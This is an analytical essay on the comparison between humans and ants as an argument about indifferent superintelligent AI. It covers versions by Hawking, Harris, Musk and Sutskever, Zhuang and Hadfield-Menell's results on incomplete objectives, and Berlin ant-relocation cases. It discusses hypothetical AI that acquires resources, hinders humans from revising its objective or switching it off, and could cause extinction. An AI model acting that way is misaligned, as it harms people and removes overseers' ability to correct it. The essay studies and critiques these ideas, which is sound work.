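# The humans-and-ants comparison for AI indifference, and its critics

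## What the ant comparison claims, and how to test it

The humans-and-ants comparison is an argument by analogy about the danger of very capable artificial intelligence. It usually starts with builders who want to put a road, a suburb or a reservoir where there is an ant nest. They bear the ants no grudge, but they may not know about the nest or may see no reason to change their plans for it, so the ants die. People who use the comparison put humans in the place of the ants and a superintelligent AI in the place of the builders, and conclude that such an AI could destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version, about a hydroelectric dam, in a Reddit question session that Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015).

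The ant comparison answers the *malice reading*, the belief that people who warn about AI risk are predicting machines that hate humans or rebel against them. Film audiences hold this belief, and so did Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, to whom Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Shermer had argued that anyone who fears an "evil" AI must be imagining a computer with traits such as vengefulness and greed, which no programmer would bother to put in. He drew on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought the gloomy scenarios came from projecting an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. Pinker saw intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and thought the goal itself came from somewhere else.

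The people Pinker criticises agree with him that intelligence does not settle what a machine wants. A brilliant machine therefore may not want to dominate anyone, but it also may not want humans to survive. Torres compares this to people building suburbs, who have the bulldozers to clear the land and destroy ant colonies without hating ants. Shermer had also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres answers that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can still wreck a city, although it has no feelings.

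### Superintelligence, indifference, alignment

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word popular, defined it in almost the same way. This definition covers only thinking, but the comparison also requires the AI to be able to act, since builders destroy ant nests with machinery. The *capability gap* between two parties is therefore how far the stronger exceeds the weaker in both thinking and acting. Torres links the two with the premise that a smarter organism can reshape its surroundings more effectively, and adds that a superintelligence could act through any electronic device it could reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites.

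*Indifference* means choosing without giving any weight, for or against, to what happens to someone. It does not imply ignorance. An indifferent builder may know exactly how many ants live in the nest and what they need. Similarly, an AI could understand human wishes perfectly well and give them no weight.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI to pursue what people want it to pursue. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function (the numerical score it tries to raise) that differs from the true welfare of the humans concerned. By that strict standard, probably every existing system is misaligned to some degree, so calling an AI misaligned does not indicate how severe the problem is. Complete indifference to humans would be a severe case.

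*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains how a mismatch can arise without any motive on the machine's part. On this account, an artificial agent has only the objective its designers programmed, whereas human employees bring their own interests to a job, and conflict with the agent arises because nobody can write down an objective completely and correctly.

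### What carries over from ants to humans

Anyone who moves from ants to humans carries over four things.

- **A large capability gap.** The builders can do almost anything to the ants, and the ants almost nothing to the builders.
- **A conflict over the same place.** The nest stands where the water or the concrete is to go. For humans the place would be the Earth, with its land, energy and raw material.
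- **No ill will.** The builders gain nothing from the ants' deaths as such.
- **No say for the weaker party.** Ants cannot object to the plans or offer the builders anything for changing them. They have no *bargaining power*, which is whatever a weaker party can offer, withhold or threaten so that the stronger one makes a deal and keeps it.

Of the comparison's four claims, the absence of ill will gets most of the attention, because it answers the reading that the danger comes from a malicious AI. It is also the easiest to grant. The other three are factual claims about a future AI and its relation to humans, and they need arguments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives one for the conflict over place. In a statement reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources,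 because they help with whatever task it has.

### A dam and an anthill

A simple calculation can illustrate how harm arises without ill will. Suppose a company can fill a reservoir to any height *h*, and its profit is 10*h* − *h*²/2, where 10*h* is income from electricity and *h*²/2 is the cost of the wall and the land, which rises faster as the water gets higher. One more unit of height adds about 10 − *h* to profit, so the company raises the water to *h* = 10, where profit is 100 − 50 = 50.

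An anthill stands at height 6. If the company stops the water there, it earns 60 − 18 = 42. Leaving the ants and their nest intact therefore costs the company 8. This is the *cost of sparing*, which is what the stronger party gives up by leaving the weaker party and its habitat alone.

Now suppose the company values the nest's survival at *w*, in the same units as profit. Stopping at 6 is worth 42 + *w*, and going on to 10 is worth 50, so the company spares the ants if *w* is above 8. A company with *w* = 0 drowns them, and so does a company with *w* = 5, which cares about the ants but not enough to stop at 6.

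Sparing a nest at height *a* below 10 costs the company (10 − *a*)²/2, so a nest at 9 costs half a unit of profit to save and a nest at 2 costs 32. A nest at 11 shows the difference between indifference and malice. An indifferent company has no reason to raise the water above 10, so sparing that nest costs it nothing. A company that valued the ants' death at 2 units would raise the water just past 11, because doing so costs only slightly more than half a unit of profit.

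An indifferent party endangers whatever lies below its waterline, and its goal determines how high that waterline is. Without the *h*²/2 term, profit is 10*h*, which has no maximum, so the water keeps rising until it floods every nest. In the online magazine Edge, Russell cites the standard example of such a goal, which is to maximise the number of paper clips. A machine with only that goal sets about converting all the matter it can reach. The ant comparison cannot settle whether a real AI would have a goal with no natural stopping point.

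### Objectives that leave something out

The company's profit formula has no term for ants. Russell stated the general result in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution terrible. In the dam example, the water height ends up in the middle of its range, while the ants' survival goes to an extreme.

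Russell says only that this happens "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether even that is obviously true. It suggests that the claim probably holds when the optimiser pushes variables to values they would never naturally take, but might not when they need only reach ordinary, plausible ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on Russell's statement in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at the extremes, and give the example of linear programming, where if an optimum exists and the permitted region has corners, an optimum can always be found at a corner.

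In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which omitting something from an AI's objective must do damage. In their model, a state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a "proxy" objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

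Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If an unmentioned attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem covers the case where it is a disaster. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives the human's utility below any given level, provided that the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds.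 If the condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. The tenth unit of something the human asked for is worth less than the first, and losing a unit of something neglected matters more when less of it remains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure. Utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting level, and the same happens with any other pair. If no attribute can fall below zero,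 an even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20, while a system that maximizes only two attributes gives each about 7.1 and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1. The loss can be larger if attributes can go negative.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that everything the human values uses up something the robot could put to other use. Anyone who applies the theorems to humanity has to show that human survival would compete with an AI's goals in that way, and by how much. The model also assumes that the robot maximises a fixed formula. Today's large language models get their behaviour from training on text and feedback, and they may not end up pursuing the score used in training, so the theorems describe them only loosely. Russell wrote for Edge that researchers did not yet understand how far better decision-making raises the danger of small errors in alignment. That is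 more cautious than Torres's view that even a slightly misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The model allows two remedies. If the robot can keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the human's utility rises. But the robot must then avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can revise the proxy at regular intervals, always naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world too quickly for the human to react, or hinder the human from changing its objective. With no limit on waste, the best result the human can guarantee is zero, by switching the robot off at once. Ants have neither remedy, since they cannot give the dam company a revised objective or switch it off.

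### When the stronger party spares the weaker

The dam calculation has one number on each side, the weight on the ants and the cost of sparing them. Real cases have more. The stronger party spares the weaker one when

care + gains from dealing with it + cost of removing it > cost of sparing it + danger of leaving it alone.

The inequality is only a way to compare the cases made by writers on ants and AI, none of whom state it in this form. All five terms are measured in whatever the stronger party values. *Care* is the weight *w*. *Gains from dealing* covers trade and any other use the stronger party has for the weaker one alive. Comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, belongs here. *Danger* is the harm the weaker party might do later if it survives.

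In the dam example, three of the terms are zero because the ants have nothing to sell, the rising water removes them for free, and they cannot hurt the company afterwards. The decision then depends on whether the company's care for the ants outweighs a cost of 8.

The malice reading makes care negative, while people who offer the ant comparison set it to zero. The outcome then depends on the other four terms, so indifference alone does not have to lead to harm. If the fleeing ants would invade the turbine hall and cause 9 units of damage, the company would spend 6 units to stop the water even if it cared nothing for their welfare. Caring about the ants would not necessarily save them either. A company that valued the nest at 9 units would still flood it if surviving ants were likely to chew through 3 units' worth of cable. Critics of the comparison mostly disagree about a particular term,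 and identifying which one avoids confusion.

### How to judge an argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument by analogy. One situation, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Here the source is the builders and the ants, the target is an AI and humanity, and the further feature is the destruction of the weaker party. Such an argument never guarantees its conclusion. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) requires, among other things, that whoever draws the inference check it against what is already known about the target.

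Counting similarities does not work as a check, because some are irrelevant to the conclusion and some count against it. The encyclopedia's example is the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple organisms might live on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold is bad for life, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars.

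The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a better procedure, which the encyclopedia also describes. The procedure is to identify why the source has the feature in question, then ask whether anything known about the target stops that reason from applying. Only a difference that does so matters, and it is called a critical disanalogy. The ants drowned because of the values of the five terms. Having two legs instead of six changes none of those terms, and the size difference between people and ants matters only if it affects one of them. Humans' ability to talk might change the gains from dealing with them. Their ability to build a rival AI might raise the danger of leaving them alone, which would make things worse for humans than for ants.

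The strength of the conclusion the speaker wants also matters. Some analogies aim to show only that an idea deserves investigation, while others aim to show that it is probable. The ant comparison is good enough to support the modest conclusion that a powerful AI could kill people without hating them. To conclude that a powerful AI probably will do so, the speaker needs estimates of the terms.

### The complaint about analogies in general

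Some critics think writers on AI risk use analogies in place of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's title led them to expect plenty of evidence, but they found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables. The three have a stake in the dispute, because they say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. But other reviewers had similar trouble with the book. The magazine Reason, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called its case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was friendlier but still could not tell how literally to take the analogies.

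Matthew Barnett made a broader objection before that book appeared. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a collection of such comparisons, refers readers to him on how analogies mislead people who mistake an illustration for support. Part of the problem is that speakers choose analogies that fit their views. Someone who doubts that a good upbringing makes an AI safe will compare it to a chimpanzee raised by people, which may be charming when young and maul them as an adult, but people raise golden retrievers too. Without some further reason to think that AI is more like the chimpanzee, the choice of animal just reflects what the speaker already believed. The same objection applies to ants, since humans also share their land with honeybees and songbirds. A vivid analogy also brings in details that nobody argued for. Ants are tiny, countless and unable to speak, and a listener who meant to accept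 only that harm doesn't require hatred may come away thinking of humanity in the same way.

The reply is that an analogy can illustrate an argument that rests on other grounds. The dam calculation gives the same result with a vineyard at height 6 instead of an anthill, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs don't mention ants. A speaker who uses the ants only to explain that argument can admit that analogies are weak evidence without weakening it. I think this reply works for the point about malice, but for little else. The calculation takes its numbers as given, so it doesn't support the claims that humans would have nothing to offer, that removing them would take few resources and that sparing them would take many. A listener who accepts those claims because of the anthill is treating the analogy as evidence.

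## Hawking's dam, and the versions by Wells, de Garis, Harris and Musk

Hawking's dam comes from a question session on the discussion website Reddit, where readers could ask him anything. CNN Money (2015) reported more than 9,000 questions within a week, making it the third-largest of its kind in the site's history. Reddit published 11 answers on 8 October 2015, over two months after the session opened. Hawking had motor neurone disease and picked words from a computer screen at about 15 a minute, according to UPI (2015), so the answers took him weeks.

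The question about evil machines came from a teacher of AI and robotics whose classes always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". In Tegmark's reprint of the exchange, the teacher tells students that the media exaggerate the dangers of AI. The teacher says the real danger is that AI, like any complicated program that nobody fully understands, may do something unexpected in an unusual case. Such a program has no motives and only ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote. Students who had seen reports of Hawking's supposed belief in "evil AI" disagreed, and the teacher asked whether the two views could be reconciled.

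Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and humans would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He told the teacher that someone who would never step on ants out of spite might still flood an anthill while running a hydroelectric project, and that humanity should avoid being in the ants' position.

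Hawking and the teacher agree that malice isn't the danger. The teacher is worried about a program that malfunctions, whereas Hawking's dam drowns the ants by working exactly as its engineers intended. More testing would help with the teacher's problem, but it would only make the dam more reliable.

The dam does not explain why an AI would want the land that humans live on. A biologist raised nearly this objection in the same session: living species compete for resources because natural selection favoured the ones that reproduced most, and an AI has no such history. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goal. He then cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argues, as Russell does, that an extremely intelligent AI will probably gather resources whatever its goal is. Hawking added that such an AI will probably also try to survive, and that it could cause problems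 for humans whose resources it takes.

The dam appears again, in nearly the same words, in Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after his death.

### Headlines about killer robots

Journalists quoted the answer accurately, but their headlines often missed the point. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reported that an AI that grew too clever might wipe people out, and likened them to ants. The story's web address mentions ants being stepped on, although Hawking had said his reader would *not* step on ants out of malice. NBC News' *Stephen Hawking Talks Killer Robots, Favorite Song in Reddit AMA* contained a joke about sending Arnold Schwarzenegger into the past. CNN Money opened with Hawking's favourite song and his bafflement at women. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) took its headline from a different answer,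 about inequality, and cut the teacher's careful question down to "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?"

All of these outlets reported the contrast between malice and competence, so anyone who read past the headlines would have found the correction. A later list, Mental Floss' *10 Things We Learned From Stephen Hawking's AMA*, used "He thought AI was risky, not evil" as its first heading.

The Independent reported two other parts of the answer less accurately. Its opening sentence gives cleverness as the reason machines might kill people, but Hawking thought cleverness dangerous only when combined with goals that differ from human ones. The newspaper also wrote that the machines might kill people "by accident". This describes the dam poorly, because the builder may know the anthill is there and accepts the ants' deaths as a foreseeable side effect.

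Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, traces the picture of AI rising against humanity to the habit of attributing human emotions and drives to machines. Hawking had corrected the biologist in much the same way eleven years earlier.

### Wells's "eatable ants"

The comparison of humans to ants is much older than computers. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in southern England and crush its army within days. In the chapter "The Man on Putney Hill", an artilleryman in hiding tells the narrator that it never was a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". He says ants build cities and have wars and revolutions until people want them out of the way and remove them.

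The soldier immediately qualifies the comparison by calling humans "eatable ants". The Martians want people as food, so they are not indifferent to whether any survive. In the inequality from the previous section, the gains from dealing with the weaker party are positive, and those gains keep the species alive, though on terms that hardly anyone would accept. The soldier expects the Martians to smash the guns, ships and railways, then systematically catch people, cage them, fatten them and breed them. They might make pets of some and train others to hunt the rest. He says outright that humans "aren't going to be exterminated".

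His own plan is to live in the drains under London, steal nothing and keep out of the way, so that the Martians take him and his followers for harmless vermin. He is betting that the Martians would lose little by sparing them and see no danger in it. Moments later he imagines his band capturing the Martians' fighting machines and turning the Heat-Ray on them, which would give the Martians a strong reason to hunt the band down. He has given up on civilisation but not on the species, because he thinks that people, who are like ants beside the Martians, may be small enough to survive, while civilisation is too big to hide.

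Wells does not present the man as an authority. The narrator is at first persuaded by him, then sees that the man has spent a week digging a burrow barely ten yards long, which the narrator could have dug in a day. At the end of the novel, ordinary bacteria kill the Martians, which also counts against the idea that creatures beneath notice can do no harm.

Earlier, the narrator draws another lesson from the comparison. As he creeps out of a house at dawn like a rat, he thinks the war should at least have taught people to pity the animals they rule.

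### De Garis and the silent machines

A century after Wells, Hugo de Garis, who was working on artificial brains in Japan, made the same comparison with machines instead of Martians. In *The Observer* in June 1999 he added that machines so superior to humans might not bother to communicate with them.

Ants and people would have no say for different reasons. A builder could not consult ants even if he wanted to, whereas a machine far cleverer than people could easily talk to them, as today's chatbots already do. If it didn't consult them, that would be a choice. The choice would make sense if people had nothing to tell or offer the machine, but whether that is true is a separate question from how clever the machine is.

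### Harris steps over the ants

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris used the comparison in a TED talk. Davey (2016) notes in *Sam Harris TED Talk* that Harris first set aside the film image of malicious robot armies. In the published text, *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, Harris (2016) points out that people do not hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them, even stepping over them on the pavement. But when their presence "seriously conflicts" with a goal, such as putting up a building, people annihilate them without a qualm.

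The people in Harris's version care about ants, but only slightly. They will lengthen their stride to avoid stepping on an ant, but they will not give up a building to save one. They resemble the dam company that valued a nest at 5 when sparing it cost 8. Good treatment that takes little effort is therefore weak evidence of good treatment when it would require a large sacrifice, because the same person may step over ants and later kill them to build. Harris's builders also kill more deliberately than Hawking's. They remove the ants because the ants are in the way, whereas the dam company only wants the water to rise.

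Harris warns that the "slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and human goals could destroy humanity, but in his example people kill ants only when the conflict is serious. He therefore needs an argument that slight differences in goals grow into serious conflicts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems about incomplete objectives are one attempt at such an argument, but they hold only under the conditions described earlier.

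His account of the capability gap also fits ants poorly, because the gap he describes is one of speed. Harris asks the audience to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He says electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so in one week the machine would do 20,000 years of human-level work. (A million weeks is about 19,200 years.) An ant that thought a million times faster would still have only an ant's thoughts, but a research team sped up that much would understand everything people said to it. A ten-second sentence would take up almost four months of the machine's thinking time, which is perhaps a better reason than de Garis's for a machine not to bother with conversation.

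### Musk's road, and what he has argued since

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, gave the most widely repeated version after Hawking's in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (April 2018). Von Aue reports in *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"* that Musk said an AI with a goal would destroy humanity if humanity happened to be in the way, "as a matter of course without even thinking about it". He added that people building a road do not hate the ants in its path, "and so, goodbye anthill".

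Harris's builders notice the ants, while Musk's do not think about them at all. Musk's version makes more sense as a claim that the AI would give humans no weight than as a claim that it would not notice them, since a superintelligence would presumably know what stood in its way.

Most of the press paid little attention to the anthill comparison. Von Aue's headline was about immortal dictators, a phrase from elsewhere in the film. GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"* called the dictator line the "money quote" and described the danger as "an evil but superintelligent computer". Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, mentioned the dictator and Frankenstein's monster but left out the ants.

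Musk is partly to blame for this. The dictator was his own image, and so was the monster, since he had promoted the film by tweeting Mary Shelley's line "You are my creator, but I am your master". Given the dictator and the road builder, reporters chose the image with a villain. The two describe different futures, since a dictator needs living subjects and a road builder has no use for ants.

In September 2020, the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Musk for a podcast. The New York Times' *Elon Musk* (2020) put his point in its title, "A.I. Doesn't Need to Hate Us to Destroy Us". In the exchange that the blogger Tony transcribed in *Elon Musk Podcast*, Swisher reminded Musk that he used to say AI would treat people like house cats, but had later switched to anthills. She recalled his point that nobody kicks over an anthill "unless you're kind of a jerk", but a highway crew rolls over it.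 Musk repeated the road example and added, "It's a risk not a prediction." His claim is therefore only that an AI could destroy people without hating them.

Musk also compares humans to apes. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he says that *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates and pushed them into very small habitats. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees now live in zoos or in patches of jungle that he compares to big cages, and he calls this one possible outcome for humans. These apes have lost most of their habitat and population, but they still exist.

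More recently, Musk has argued that an AI might have reasons to keep people. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of xAI's model Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity and that he wanted to be around to see it either way. He went into more detail in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that he expects the human share of total intelligence to fall below one per cent and does not think humans will control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

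But xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argues that an AI with that aim would be curious about humanity, which is more interesting than "a bunch of rocks". He adds that getting rid of people would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells. When Patel pointed out that humans are hardly expanding chimpanzees' territory, Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones instead.

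A curious AI would have a reason to want people around, and the point about solar cells means it would give up less by sparing them. Musk's road-building comparison included neither consideration. He acknowledged that these were "only probabilities" and that an AI might not keep to its mission.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, finds the argument from curiosity hopeless. He argues that an AI trying to make the world as interesting as possible would compare humans with everything else it could make or do with the same energy, rather than with rocks. If robots are dull because they are all alike, it could build different ones. An AI that remade humanity to be as interesting as possible might keep people alive, but Mowshowitz doubts they would enjoy it. And if the AI's aim is to understand the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to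 answer if humanity goes nowhere.

This reply works well if the AI maximises a single quantity, as Musk's argument suggests it would. It is weaker against his point about solar cells, which can hold even if humans are not the best use of anything, as long as removing them would gain the AI very little and the AI values their survival at least slightly more than that gain.

### Sutskever's highway, and the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

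Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, replaced the ants with animals that people like. In The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023), a video made from interviews for the documentary *iHuman*, he says that a very powerful AI would not actively hate humans or want to harm them. He observes that people feel a lot of affection for animals but do not ask their permission to build a highway between two cities. He expects truly autonomous AIs acting on their own behalf to treat humans the same way by default.

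Unlike Musk, Sutskever does not mention anything dying. The animals have no say in the matter, and human affection for them does not give them one. Someone who loves deer can still vote for the highway. An AI that was fond of humanity might likewise make each decision without consulting people.

Sutskever has since argued, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling* (2025), for building AI that cares about sentient life, meaning beings that can feel. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also wants AI to care. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, he thinks the best hope is an AI that behaves towards people like a mother. He compares humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub who, as Fortune quotes him, should worry unless they can be "very sure that it's not gonna want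 to kill you" when it grows up. This comparison brings back the motive that Hawking and Musk had tried to remove, so a listener who hears about both the tiger and the anthill could fairly ask whether the AI is supposed to want people dead.

In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, an essay that blames billionaires more than machines, the commentator Cook (2026) assumes that a superintelligence would probably have no more regard for humans than humans have for "ants or spiders". This version keeps the low regard but omits the construction project, without which a lack of regard would not kill anything.

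### From one anthill to all of humanity

The versions that describe a project or a takeover differ in what the stronger party does and in how much the weaker one loses.

| Version | What the stronger party does | How the harm comes about | What the weaker party loses | Care for the weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's artilleryman, 1898 | Conquers the country and farms its people | Deliberately | Civilisation and freedom | None, but people are food |
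| Hawking, 2015 | Floods a valley | As a foreseeable side effect | One anthill | None mentioned |
| Harris, 2016 | Puts up a building | Deliberately | The ants on the plot | Some, when it costs little |
| Musk's road, 2018 and 2020 | Builds a road | As a side effect, without a thought | One anthill | None |
| Musk's primates | Spreads across the land | Gradually | Most of its habitat | Zoos and pockets of jungle |
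| Sutskever, 2023 | Builds a highway | As a side effect | Its say, and some habitat | Affection |

The weaker species does not die out in any of these versions. A dam floods one valley, and the ants in the next valley are unaffected. Yet Musk concludes that an AI could destroy humanity, and Harris concludes that it could destroy "us".

The warnings of 2026 are explicitly about all of humanity. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Reuters (2026) ran the headline *'AI could kill all humans'*, and in May Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported a similar warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *The Problem* (2024), a position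 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, cites a widely endorsed statement on the "risk of extinction". Someone who learned from the anthill comparison why AI might be dangerous could easily think it supports these claims too, but it shows only how a powerful AI could destroy whatever was on its building site.

Defenders of the comparison can fairly answer that Hawking puts humanity as a whole in the place of a single anthill, and all humans live on one planet. If the valley is the Earth, there is no next valley. This is probably what Hawking meant, but the speaker then has to explain why the project would be as big as the Earth, and can't do that with a story about a dam.

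Sutskever offers an explanation in the same Guardian video, where he says it is "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will cover the entire surface of the Earth. Omohundro's argument, which Hawking borrowed, is weaker on this point because it gives an AI a reason to want more resources, but not a reason to want any particular amount.

Many small projects could also use up a planet's land. If each project takes 1 per cent of the original land, nothing is left after a hundred. If the builders become choosier as land gets scarce, and each project takes 1 per cent of what remains, then 69 projects take half the land and about 460 take 99 per cent, but some always remains. A species that needs a minimum area would still die out once the remaining land fell below it, and the gorillas in Musk's version may be nearing that limit. Which pattern an AI would follow depends on how much it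 wants and on what it must give up for each further piece of land.

Road builders do not chase the ants that get away, so an AI's indifference alone would kill every human only if its project took away something that people need everywhere, such as food or breathable air. An AI that hunted down the survivors would need another reason, most likely that it thought them dangerous.

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, doubts that even this reason would be enough. He shares the worry about superintelligence but complains that people jump from "vastly more intelligent than us" to "exterminate us" as if every step in between were obvious. An AI that saw humans as a threat could still negotiate with them, deter them, manipulate them or make itself indispensable.

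That is a reasonable objection to predictions of a deliberate extermination. It has less force against Hawking's dam example, because a builder who only wants the valley needs no strategy for the ants. Kornetzke's other point does apply to the dam. He argues that the Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's matter and energy, so a sufficiently capable machine could go elsewhere. But builders tend to start with the nearest suitable valley, and the nearest material for an AI made on Earth is the Earth itself.

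## What builders do with real ant nests

Some builders who find ants in their way stop and move them, whereas the ant comparison assumes that builders carry on building. The work of engineers, officials and conservationists who deal with ant nests provides a way to test that assumption.

In February 2020, less than two years after Musk said "goodbye anthill" on film, his company Tesla began felling 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for its first European car factory. According to The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin*, the company had to rehouse forest ants, reptiles and five bats, and workers were to dig out many ant colonies with shovels and small excavators. Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla searches for bats and resettles ants in preparation for German gigafactory* mentions a list of environmental measures that Tesla had published.

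Both reports describe plans. Neither records how many nests Tesla moved at Grünheide or whether the colonies survived, so the case is evidence only that a large company accepted the duty to move ants.

The duty did not save the forest either. Environmental groups sued over the threat to wildlife and water, but a court in Frankfurt an der Oder ruled for Tesla, according to DW's *Tesla can cut down German forest for 'gigafactory'* (2020). Another ruling stopped the felling for a time, according to DW's *When conservationism and construction clash in Germany*, but Tesla got its site and opened the factory in 2022.

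Deutsche Bahn's *We protect even the smallest creatures* describes a smaller job, in which the German railway company moved two nests of *Formica polyctena*, a red wood ant, from the site of Karower Kreuz station in northern Berlin. Workers pack the anthill into a large paper sack, set it down at its new site and spread a circle of sugar around it. The company says it does this whenever it comes across the species during construction. It is describing its own conservation work, and it does not report whether the two colonies survived.

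The dam example left out the option of moving the ants. There the company had to drown the nest or give up 8 units of profit. Suppose it can instead pay 1 unit to carry the nest uphill, and the colony has a four in five chance of surviving the move. A company that values the nest at only 5 units would now move it, paying 1 unit for an expected gain of 4. So would any company that values the nest above 1.25 units. When rescue is this cheap, a company that cares only a little about the ants will try to save them, but one that doesn't care at all will still drown them unless somebody forces it to move them.

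### One nest and 2,500 homes

In September 2025, a single ant nest appeared to be holding up a new district of Berlin. The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* reported that the Groth Group, which was planning homes for about 6,000 people at Lichterfelde-Süd, had found an anthill there in July. Groth asked to move it, but the conservation authority refused because it was too late in the year. Builders may move a nest only between mid-March and mid-May, so that the colony has time to prepare its new home for winter.

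The ants were *Formica polyctena* again, living under brambles and hop vines, according to BERLINboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025). Groth had already moved 993 sand lizards off the land, a former US Army training ground. The authority agreed to a temporary arrangement based on a 25-metre zone around the nest, so that work could continue. If the builders left a circle of that radius alone, they would lose about 0.2 hectares, roughly 0.5% of the 36 hectares due for development. Groth was more worried about time, because it had to show that the land was free of protected lizards and ants before clearing it in 2026.

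By March 2026 Groth was selling most of the project, and BERLINboxx's publisher blamed the nest. In *Wenn Ameisen das Bautempo bestimmen*, Schmeichel (2026) complained that ants seemed to count for more than people in Berlin. He cited official figures showing that species protection was an issue at 17 of the city's housing projects and had delayed 11 of them.

The city government's account is different. In *Nach Teilrückzug des Investors*, Brychcy and Zillich (2026), members of Berlin's parliament, asked it whether an anthill had stood in Groth's way. The government replied in April that Groth and the district had together solved the problem of the extra nest, that one anthill was no obstacle to the project and that the project was on schedule. It said it did not know why Groth had withdrawn. A government that wants housing has reasons to play down a delay, but later events fit its account.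 In June the new partners invited bids for preparing the site, now planned for about 2,700 homes, and WÖHR + BAUER said in *Start der Ausschreibung zur Erschließung* (2026) that it hoped to start construction that year.

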